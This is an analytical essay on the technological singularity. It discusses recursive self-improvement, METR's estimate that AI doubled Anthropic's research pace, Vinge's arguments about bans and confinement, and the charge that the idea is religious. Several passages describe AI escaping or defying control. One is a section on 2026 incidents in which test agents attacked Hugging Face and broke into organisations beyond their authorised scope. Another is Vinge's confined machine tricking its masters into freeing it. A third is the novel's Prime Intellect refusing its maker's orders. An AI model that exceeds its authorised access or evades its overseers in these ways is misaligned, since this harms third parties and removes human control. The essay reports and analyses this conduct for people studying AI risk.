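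AI systems have since started to improve parts of their own software and training methods. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) describes two. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly changes its own programming software and tests the results, and AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some used to train its underlying language model. Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician, does not think they come close to a self-sustaining process. He compares them to attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but cannot get them to keep one another going.

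The comparison explains why full recursive self-improvement may be a long way off, but an AI system does not have to sustain itself to speed up research. People can supply whatever it lacks, as they do now, and the pace of research then depends on how much of the work still needs them.

Walsh also asks why human-level intelligence should be a tipping point, since it is only one region on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches upwards. It may matter because humans now do AI research, so machines can take over only when they match human researchers. But machines might surpass different researchers at different tasks over many years, which would make the change gradual.

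### Faster or more intelligent?

Yudkowsky's series concerns only speed, and Walsh uses Vinge's example of the dog to argue that speed is not enough. Hutter imagines a society of software minds that keeps speeding up. The minds would notice nothing if their world sped up with them. People outside would soon be unable to follow events. The minds would have good reasons to compress their messages, and perfectly compressed information looks just like random noise. Hutter therefore asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

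People outside could still judge the results, since they could test a new drug or check a proof without following the discussion that produced it. Speed alone would also matter a great deal, because a community of ordinary scientists running a thousand times faster would do a century of work in about five weeks. Hutter thinks outsiders would be in serious danger if the software society kept turning more matter into computers, because they would be competing with it for resources and could probably only flee. His question is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "intelligence explosion", but it doesn't make the event less important.

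### What AI has done for programmers

By 2026, AI companies were using their own models to build new ones, so outsiders could begin to look for the feedback. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has measured how long experienced software developers take to do tasks with and without AI. In its early-2025 study, AI made tasks take 19 per cent longer. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18 per cent for returning developers and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both of these later estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks late-2025 AI probably did speed developers up, perhaps by much more among the people and tasks missing from the experiment.

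People give much higher figures when they estimate their own gains. Respondents to a May survey by METR (2026) typically thought AI tools made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

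Even accurate answers would not show how much faster a whole company was moving. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a job that do not speed up limit the gain. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If AI does half the work twelve times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the job would go only twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because people now have to review much more code.

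Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes progress on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic calls reproducing results a prerequisite for original research. It also considers the possibility that progress will stall but, according to The Decoder, thinks this unlikely because no curve has flattened yet. That is weak evidence, since growth can look strong for years after the next technology has failed to arrive.

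### Twice as fast at Anthropic?

In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. As Noahpinion summarises his case, OpenAI's data showed that AI could automate only short stretches of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, each increase in AI ability should add less speed than the last, and faster progress would require exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

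METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) challenged the last of these points two months later. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

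The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. This last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

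Some of the evidence comes from models that aren't public. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in its Haiku 5.5 documentation because METR included newer, unreleased models. thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump and an otherwise unchanged trend. Naam's reading in September was therefore reasonable on the evidence he had.

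METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of it, though other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI would be adding about 80 per cent of the old pace and other factors about 20 per cent. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly helps people with their work and does little of it entirely on its own.

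Anthropic's employees were more enthusiastic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, those who used the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the company.

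Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

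Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the data come from Anthropic, which redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic also had a reason to look fast, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reason to look slow, because of its own safety thresholds.

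### Will the pace double again?

If METR's estimate is right, one doubling of the pace shows that AI can speed up AI research, but not that each speed-up leads to a larger one. A single year of faster progress is consistent with Yudkowsky's series, in which the pace has to double again in half the time, but also with a case where manufacturing always takes a year and the pace doubles once and then stays the same.

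Progress has also sped up before because of a new method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and none on the fourth. It came around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for these models rose roughly two to three times as fast as those for other models. Anyone who mistook that acceleration for machines improving themselves would have expected much more progress than a new method could deliver.

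METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But Infobae notes that METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in this conclusion. METR also warns that its index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could make progress look faster than it is.

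According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up, but that each unit of progress had cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, as Hanson had expected. This is compatible with METR's estimate, because a company can double its pace despite diminishing returns if it adds enough effort. An explosion would require AI to supply that effort faster than the difficulty rises.

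The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks machines that improve themselves would keep speeding up. Noahpinion quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has recently excelled at, because researchers can check the answers and give machines thousands of rounds of practice. He says today's AIs already work about ten times as fast as people and need no nights or weekends off, so each automated researcher would do roughly fifty times as much work a week as a human one. His figure is about right, since working ten times as fast for 168 hours a week instead of 40 gives a factor of 42. But progress may grow more slowly than the amount of work. If it rose only with the square root of the work, fifty times the work would make progress about seven times as fast.

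Klainerman rejects the comparison with mathematics as well. He accepts that many of the recent AI proofs are correct, but thinks the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts, for which nobody can write down a score to maximise. He expects that people will still make the major improvements in AI that need new ideas for the foreseeable future. If so, Patel's researchers might quickly exhaust the present methods, then have to wait for a person to think of the next one.

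## Could anyone control or prevent it?

If self-improving machines keep speeding up, people will have little time to correct mistakes, so they will have to decide in advance whether to build such machines and how to restrain them. In 1993 Vinge doubted that either a ban or restraints would work. He thought that competition would defeat a ban and that a superhuman mind would escape any confinement. He also thought that rules strict enough to make such a machine safe would leave it weaker than rivals without rules.

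### Competition and bans

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation gives its owners an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so he thought a law against superhuman machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. He cited Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, which imagines such a law. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

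That last claim is the hardest to accept. A government that expects the machine to kill its builders along with everyone else gains nothing by building it first. Suppose two rivals each have to choose whether to build. Each values winning the race at 10 points, losing it at −5, and a world where nobody builds at 0, while a catastrophe costs each of them 100 points. If both build, each is equally likely to win. With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe whenever anyone builds, the first rival can expect these results:

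| | Second rival stops | Second rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| First rival stops | 0 | −24 |
| First rival builds | −12 | −18 |

The first rival does better by building if the second is going to build, as Vinge argues, but by stopping if it is sure the second will stop. If the chance of catastrophe were only 1 per cent, building would be the better choice whatever the other did. In this example, building alone is no longer the better choice once that chance reaches about 9 per cent.

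A ban fails under competition when the rivals think the danger is small, or when neither can tell whether the other has stopped. Both conditions may well hold, but better evidence of the danger could change the first, and inspections could change the second. Vinge treated the Singularity as an inevitable result of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible.

In the 1998 exchange, Anders Sandberg questioned whether the winner would get as much as the racers imagine. A technology would give its first owner power over everyone else only if nothing else could stop it and the owner was far enough ahead to detect and prevent every rival project. The owner would also have to be willing to use it, even against desperate opponents. Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions, because the United States could not stop other countries from developing them. That history supports Vinge's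 point that it is hard to keep a weapon to oneself, although the nuclear powers later managed to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons.

Vinge saw competition as a danger as well as an obstacle. In his replies he imagined two states with military programs for superhuman intelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win final victory. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the last hours of the race, when both take very big risks. He thought this might be an extinction event.

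### A prisoner with 19,000 years to think

Vinge argues against confinement by imagining a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors. In one week of outside time, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to think, more than three times as long as people have had writing. It seems hopeless to design a prison that could withstand that much planning.

The prisoner would have time to work through everything it already knew, but it would learn about its masters extremely slowly. If one of them took ten seconds to ask a question, the prisoner would wait nearly four months to hear the end of it. Suppose the only link to the outside carries 100 bits a second, a rate Vinge mentions elsewhere in the essay as useful to stroke victims. Over the week it would carry about 60 million bits, or roughly 400 characters for each of the prisoner's years.

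A confined machine has a better chance of escaping because its masters want something from it. In the original essay, it comes up with "helpful advice" that happens to set it free. For the *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge shortened this to "a way to escape", which loses the most interesting part, that the masters may carry out the escape plan themselves, thinking it is something else. They could prevent this by letting no information out, but then they would have no reason to keep the machine.

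Eric Drexler had proposed a compromise in which people would confine superhuman machines with walls or rules, examine what they produced, and use only what was safe. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". This approach should work well when an answer is much easier to check than to find. For example, anyone can check the two prime factors of a huge number by multiplying them. It works badly for a new drug or an economic policy, whose full effects might take years to discover. Competition would also discourage checking, because a company that checked every answer would fall behind one that trusted its machine.

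Good's condition was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Taken literally, this is circular, since people could trust the machine's instructions only if it were already docile. It makes more sense as a procedure in which each machine, while people can still check it, helps them control a slightly better one. The weakness is that the risk of failure accumulates over generations. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing on its docility, and people could not catch a failure and go back, the chance that fifty in a row would succeed is only about 60 per cent.

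### Obedience to the letter

The rules Vinge had in mind were Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. In Asimov's stories, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws. Vinge found the dream behind these laws wonderful, because a willing servant with a thousand times a person's abilities could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. But he thought any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly inferior to one without them, so people would prefer the more dangerous kind.

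The disadvantage of restricting a machine depends on how far it falls behind unrestricted ones. If performance doubles every year, rules that cut a machine's performance by a fifth set it back by about four months, and rules that cut it by half set it back by a year. A developer with a six-month lead would stay ahead under the first set of rules but not the second. Some rules may not put a developer at a disadvantage, since customers presumably prefer a machine that stays within its instructions.

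Roger Williams imagined the opposite problem, a machine whose rules do not weaken it at all. He wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and, according to Fandom, published it on the website Kuro5hin in 2002. In the novel, a programmer called Lawrence builds Prime Intellect, a supercomputer that has to follow Asimov's laws. According to Williams's blurb, Lawrence had ordained that it could not, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. Once it has the power, it therefore makes everyone immortal and satisfies nearly every whim. The blurb describes a future without war, sickness or fear, "and nothing to do". Some six hundred years later, Caroline, one of the oldest people alive, passes the time in a sport whose players die in elaborate and painful ways. Prime Intellect permits this because the harm is voluntary and temporary.

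Prime Intellect becomes uncontrollable without being hostile or disobedient. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams calls the failure a "Second Law lock-out". The second law makes the machine obey orders unless they conflict with the first. Once it concludes that people would suffer without its protection, an order to stop protecting them conflicts with the first law, so it will not obey one even from its maker. Williams notes that the change in his novel effectively happens in 1988, before anyone had done the work on goal systems that might have warned Lawrence. Prime Intellect eventually falls, and Lawrence and Caroline die natural deaths decades later.

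Bostrom's view that creators can choose a machine's values suggests a different answer to Vinge. A rule only restrains a machine from doing what it would otherwise do, so a machine that shared its makers' goals would need no restraints and would not be handicapped in competition. Bostrom thought it a mistake to assume that a sufficiently intelligent being would revolt in favour of some worthier goal. In his view, a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one.

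This avoids Vinge's dilemma if the makers can specify what they want and build it into the machine. Even then, they may ask for the wrong thing, as Lawrence does. Few people would object to preventing harm, but Lawrence does not foresee what a machine would do if it could prevent all harm.

### Would it want power, and could it take it alone?

Other participants in the 1998 exchange doubted that superhuman minds would be such formidable opponents. Michael Nielsen thought these minds might want resources that people hardly use. He added that people could harness them to some extent, as people have harnessed the *Penicillium* fungus, or as the fungus has harnessed people. That is comforting as long as the resources are different. If they are not, superhuman minds could harm people without hating them, as people destroy animals' homes to build roads.

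Max More points out that a superintelligence would depend on money and the cooperation of others. This suggests that people would have some leverage, since they could refuse to sell, lend or cooperate. But the agents More says it would have to work with include other machines as well as people and companies, and a program that can run as a thousand copies may get much of the help it needs from those copies. People can also refuse to cooperate only if they know whom they are dealing with.

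Vinge found one reason for hope in how superhuman minds might choose to behave. He remembered Good proposing a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge could not find where Good had written it, and said most of his friends did not believe in it because it is hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. One possible gain is that a superhuman mind might expect to meet a still greater one and hope that the greater mind would look at its record, though it would have to believe that the greater mind cared.

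### Is it safer to improve people?

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, since people would take part in the change themselves. By the end of his essay, he was sure only that it might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also made humans see competition as deadly. Vinge thought a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one descended from animals that fought with teeth and claws.

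He had similar doubts about amplifying groups. Software that helped people work as a team might greatly help an engineering project, but in politics it would only enforce the power of whoever made the rules. Even if the internet and all of humanity woke up together, the result could seem a nightmare, as it does in Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*.

Vinge's point that evolution made humans fierce leaves out the affection for their children and the sense of fairness it also gave them. A machine built from scratch would have neither unless its makers supplied them. Amplified people would start with motives that others understand and that institutions have long experience of restraining. But those institutions work because no single person is much more capable than everyone else. Amplification therefore seems safer if it is slow and widely shared, and it is least safe if a few people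 get it first, as Vinge's reviewer described.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a contributor in 1998 who was still in his teens, did not want control at all. He warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He did not know whether superhuman minds would upgrade people or take them apart for spare atoms, but he would side with the superhuman minds if he had to choose. He believed that moral questions have true answers, and that greater minds would be better at finding them and more likely to act on them. If such minds exterminated people, he thought, they would have reasons that the victims would accept if they were intelligent enough.

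Yudkowsky also opposed building fixed goals into a machine, because he thought they would make it unpredictable, whereas Vinge thought rules would make it weak. An order to serve humans would not protect people if the machine came to understand "humans" as including robots, or "serve" as "exterminate". Yudkowsky admitted that if morality depends on the observer, he could be "suicidally wrong". Bostrom's park bench example shows how he could be wrong, since a mind might understand everything people have ever thought about goodness and still care only about benches.

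Yudkowsky later described how he abandoned this view. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalls that from 1996 to 2000 he wanted any superintelligence as fast as possible, preferably through a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that tried every approach at once. Around 2000 he started working on giving an AI a morality, but only as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. Because he admitted his mistake a little at a time, he could keep repairing his old strategy, and he still wanted to start programming as soon as he had the money.

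In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes breaking with his earlier designs in late 2002, when he finally saw what they would have done if anyone had managed to build them. He decided he had to stop and say that he did not yet know how to do it. He had assumed that the best available project was good enough, but he writes that "I was not being graded on a curve", since even the most careful team in the world can build something that kills everyone.

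He gave the same answer to the claim that careful developers lose to careless ones. He suspected that researchers who made this claim could vividly imagine rivals beating them to the discovery, but not their own mistake killing six billion people. In the essay's comments, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied that solving safety first would probably take longer than building the first powerful machine, so Yudkowsky was unlikely to finish first. Another reader objected that going faster is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Both were right. The likelihood of losing the race doesn't give a careful team a reason to build a machine it expects to be fatal, but the team's restraint doesn't stop other developers from building one.

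Yudkowsky's later proposals are directed at those who would keep racing. In 2008 he thought the usual arguments against government bans were more or less correct. According to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he has since called for a moratorium that states would enforce by military action if necessary, such as destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Governments that believed the title would have no reason to race, so the threat of force is for those that do not believe it. Yudkowsky therefore takes Vinge's competition argument seriously but rejects its conclusion.

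### A superhuman police force

In Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), a superhuman mind called the Eschaton controls people rather than the other way round. It arises from computer networks on Earth in the twenty-first century and scatters most of the population across distant planets. It tells them that it is not their god and leaves them alone except for one rule. Nobody may use faster-than-light travel, which also makes time travel possible, to change the Eschaton's past, because that could prevent it from ever existing.

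One of the societies that result, the New Republic, has banned most advanced technology to preserve its aristocratic order. The ban works until a travelling civilisation called the Festival reaches one of its colonies, drops telephones from the sky and offers people almost anything in exchange for information or entertainment. The colony's society collapses within weeks. The story is a comic version of the competition argument, because the New Republic can ban inventions only among its own subjects. Its navy then heads for the colony by a route that bends the rule about time travel, and an engineer secretly working for the Eschaton sabotages the fleet.

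The Eschaton can enforce its ban because it is always watching and is far more powerful than anyone it polices. Governments have neither advantage over one another. People in the novel have a great deal of freedom under the Eschaton, but only because its interests happen to require little of them.

### The companies in 2026

Vinge's arguments became practical questions in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, concluded that AI agents in one of the company's own tests had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's investigation the same month found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test would score them. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

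These agents did not need a million-fold advantage in speed, so confinement can fail for far more ordinary reasons than the one Vinge gave. But he was right that time matters. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended, which Vinge's prisoner would have experienced as 19,000 years. Unlike Vinge's prisoner, the agents remained on machines their makers controlled, and OpenAI could move to contain them.

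Both companies then held back some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing part of its training for two weeks and delaying its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models after another agent exceeded its limits in September. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

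A leading company gave up time and a product while its rivals were close behind, which is not what one would expect from a simple version of the competition argument. The reason may be partly commercial, since few customers would pay for an agent that attacks strangers. To that extent, safety and competition favor the same choice.

But each company stopped after a failure of its own, and the others carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same week that OpenAI announced its September pause, and Google presented a new flagship model days later. In February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. These events are a clear example of Vinge's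 argument that competition would keep developers from stopping.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. The other two steps require rivals to act as well. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

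OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules three days before Amodei's essay. This fits a company that would accept limits if its rivals had to accept them too, although large companies may also like rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. On 29 September the companies instead got a voluntary accord with the White House. Six companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. President Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

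These events support a limited version of Vinge's argument. Competition made it hard for any one company to stop for long and discouraged the American government from making them all stop. They do not test his stronger claim that a ban would fail even if every government feared the result, because the leading governments neither shared that fear nor tried a ban.

An agreement to slow down would also need a way for each side to see what the others were doing. METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows that this is still far off. Anthropic withheld so much evidence from the published version that its competitors would have to trust METR's judgment of how fast Anthropic was progressing.

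## Is this vision of a posthuman future a religious one?

Some critics see the singularity as a religious hope in technical language. The phrase "the Rapture for nerds" sums up this charge. Many evangelical Christians expect a Rapture, in which Jesus will suddenly carry believers off to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* traces the phrase to MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* and calls it "clearly dismissive and ironic". A character in the novel says it, but in her world the singularity did happen, and the uploaded people's descendants on Jupiter are dangerous. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* uses the same joke to mock Kurzweil and puts Yudkowsky among those who "feared the day of judgment".

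In the 1998 exchange, the novelist David Brin wrote that for most of history people had hoped to reach a higher state through prayer, moral conduct or mental discipline. More recently, some had put their faith in knowledge and skill instead, an attitude he called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxism, Freud's psychology, eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter, space colonies and the belief that encryption would bring perfect freedom. He noticed that people with such hopes often felt contempt for ordinary society, which can treat nerds unkindly.

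Brin's argument is stronger than the joke because it draws on past examples. Nuclear reactors and encryption both work, but neither changed human life as much as enthusiasts expected. However, Brin lists only hopes that disappointed people. Edward Jenner must have sounded just as extravagant in 1801 when he wrote that vaccination would wipe out smallpox, and he was right. Brin himself thought a singularity highly likely because he found the alternative "simply too awful to accept". He believed weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that people would need much more wisdom to survive. That is a reason to hope for a singularity rather than to expect one, so his own prediction is an example of the habit he was describing.

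### The parallels with apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison with religion. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds that popular books on robotics and AI share three features with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from this world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. A book-length version, also called *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), extends the comparison to virtual reality.

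Geraci's (2010) main examples in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* are Moravec and Kurzweil. He explains that they feel alienated by bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Their new world is cyberspace, which people would reach by uploading themselves into machine bodies. They also expect a resurrection, in which future minds simulate the dead so accurately that the copies are as good as the originals.

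Kurzweil is fairly open about the religious side of his vision. Geraci notes that Kurzweil describes his work as a "spiritual quest" and writes of the need for a new religion. Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread until the universe itself wakes up, and Williams quotes him calling this "about as close to God as I can imagine". Williams denies that Kurzweil is a cult guru, but ends his review by suggesting that if Kurzweil is right, our great-grandchildren will hold his book in mind as people now hold the Torah in their hands.

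*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends the comparison to people who fear AI. It divides a typical prophecy of the end of the world into six stages: a corrupt world, a warning, a time of suffering, a crisis that threatens everyone, a rescue by some higher power and a perfect new age. In the AI version, people suffer because they lose their jobs, and the crisis comes from a superintelligence that does not share human values. The rescuers are the researchers who work out how to make it share those values.

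Vinge fits this pattern less well than Kurzweil. He predicts a sudden change and transformed beings, but he treats human extinction as a possible outcome and promises nobody a place in the new world. He also does not suggest that believing in the singularity would help anyone survive it. Still, Vinge ended the 1993 essay by endorsing the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what a mind becomes once it passes beyond our comprehension.

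### Does the resemblance count against it?

Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as "repressed ancient anxieties", but this does not follow. One of Thelot's own examples is a story in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last moment, and a real asteroid would be just as dangerous even if its story resembled the Book of Revelation. The pattern also roughly fits the history of the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists warned that common industrial gases would destroy it, governments later agreed to phase the gases out, and the layer is now recovering.

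The resemblance to religion is a reason to check the arguments more carefully, because people who long to escape death may accept weak ones. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions that the world was about to end. That record is a reason to ask what makes the latest prediction different.

To argue that his vision is not religious, Vinge would have to point to his evidence. He based his thirty-year estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which anyone can check. The claim that better machines will speed up the design of still better ones can also be tested, and METR's study of Anthropic is an early attempt. Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came after 2030, so readers will be able to see whether he was wrong.

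*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) makes the more serious accusation that no such evidence exists. It classifies believers as fideists, people who rely on faith without support from reasoning or observation, and adds that even religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz considered fideism little more than wishful thinking. The label was too harsh even in 2011, because Chalmers had published an argument with explicit premises the year before, and people who rely on an argument are not relying on faith alone, even if the argument fails.

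The accusation is fairer of other parts of the vision. Nobody has observed a mind as far above ours as ours is above a dog's. No experiment could show that a copy of a dead person is that person, because the copy would presumably claim to be them either way. The claim that nobody can know anything about the posthuman world is also hard to test in advance. Some people use it to end discussions, and Sandberg compared them to religious believers who say "It is the Will of God".

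Some defenders deny that the vision is religious. Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* compares the singularity to heart transplants, which can look miraculous but are only science. The comparison is less convincing because heart transplants have been done and the singularity has not happened. Yudkowsky gives a better answer in the science journalist John Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He says that he is not religious, and that humanity should treat religion like any other mistake by saying "Oops" and getting on with life. Over several years, he came to treat his own early devotion to the singularity the same way.

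In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) agrees that the singularity is not itself a religion but considers it compatible with religious views.

Geraci thinks the religious content of these books matters whether or not their predictions are accurate, because the books influence funding and what the public expects of robots. He does not argue that the predictions are false, but he does claim that such beliefs result from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic tradition. He contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto finds sacred power in both natural and manufactured things. Factories there that installed early industrial robots often invited priests to perform rituals, and workers brought flowers. The example shows that people can welcome robots religiously without expecting an apocalypse, but it does not show where Vinge got his idea. Vinge traced his own interest to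 a story he wrote at school about a chimpanzee.

### Two kinds of posthuman

Geraci's comparison best fits people who hope to leave their bodies behind. Transhumanists, who want to overcome human limits through technology, often imagine a posthuman as an improved version of a person's own mind. The Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS) quotes Kurzweil's hope that our minds will be "freed from the enclosure of our skulls" and run on something millions of times faster than living tissue. Kurzweil regards himself as a pattern that persists over time, so he would count the same pattern in a machine as himself.

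Many literary theorists use the word "posthuman" differently, partly because of N. Katherine Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). Hayles recalls reading a passage in Moravec's *Mind Children* where a robot surgeon transfers a person's mind into a computer. She found it a nightmare and set out to learn how scientists had come to believe that a mind could leave its body without losing anything important.

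Much of Hayles's answer concerns the theory of information that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. Shannon measured information by how many messages a sender could have chosen and how likely each was. Choosing one of eight equally likely messages conveys three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The measure is the same whether the message is a declaration of love or a share price, and whether it travels as sound or ink. This was what telephone engineers needed. Hayles argues that later thinkers mistook this useful simplification for a fact about the world, and began to treat information as more essential than the matter that carries it. She objects that information always needs a physical medium, and that human minds depend on human bodies.

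Hayles also questions the kind of self that transhumanists want to preserve. Liberal thinkers have traditionally described a person as an independent individual who owns himself and acts by conscious will. Hayles thinks this picture was never accurate, and that people who work closely with intelligent machines have even less reason to believe it. In her sense, people can become posthuman without any change to their biology. Kurzweil keeps the independent individual and gives him endless life and far more power, so by Hayles's standard his posthuman is still largely the traditional liberal human. She would prefer a posthuman who uses the new machines but accepts death and dependence on the material world.

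Kurzweil could reply that he never proposed information without a medium, since an uploaded mind would run on hardware and, he expects, have a virtual body when it needs one. A harder question for him is how much of a mind depends on hormones, hunger and the feeling of moving about. If much of it does, a copy of the brain alone would soon think differently from the original. Engineers might then have to simulate much of the body, and Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second, which covers only the brain, would be too low. That would make uploading harder, but not impossible. Hayles's wish that people accept death is a separate question of values that engineering cannot settle.

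Vinge wrote about both kinds of posthuman. Erythrina in "True Names" hopes to outlive her body in the network, much as Kurzweil hopes to outlive his. The Tines of *A Fire Upon the Deep* are closer to Hayles's view, because nobody could separate a pack's mind from the bodies that make it up.

### Who would be saved?

Literary critics have also read singularity fiction for its politics and economics. Joshua Raulerson's *Singularities* (2013) discusses the novels alongside transhumanist writing and contemporary digital culture. Some critics see the superhuman mind as a picture of modern finance, in which contracts and markets seem to act by themselves. *Accelerando* supports this reading, since its self-aware corporations overtake the people who made them, and Geraci notes that some of its posthumans use uploaded minds as currency. Critics have also compared singularity fiction to Marxism, because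 both describe history as heading for a final transformation.

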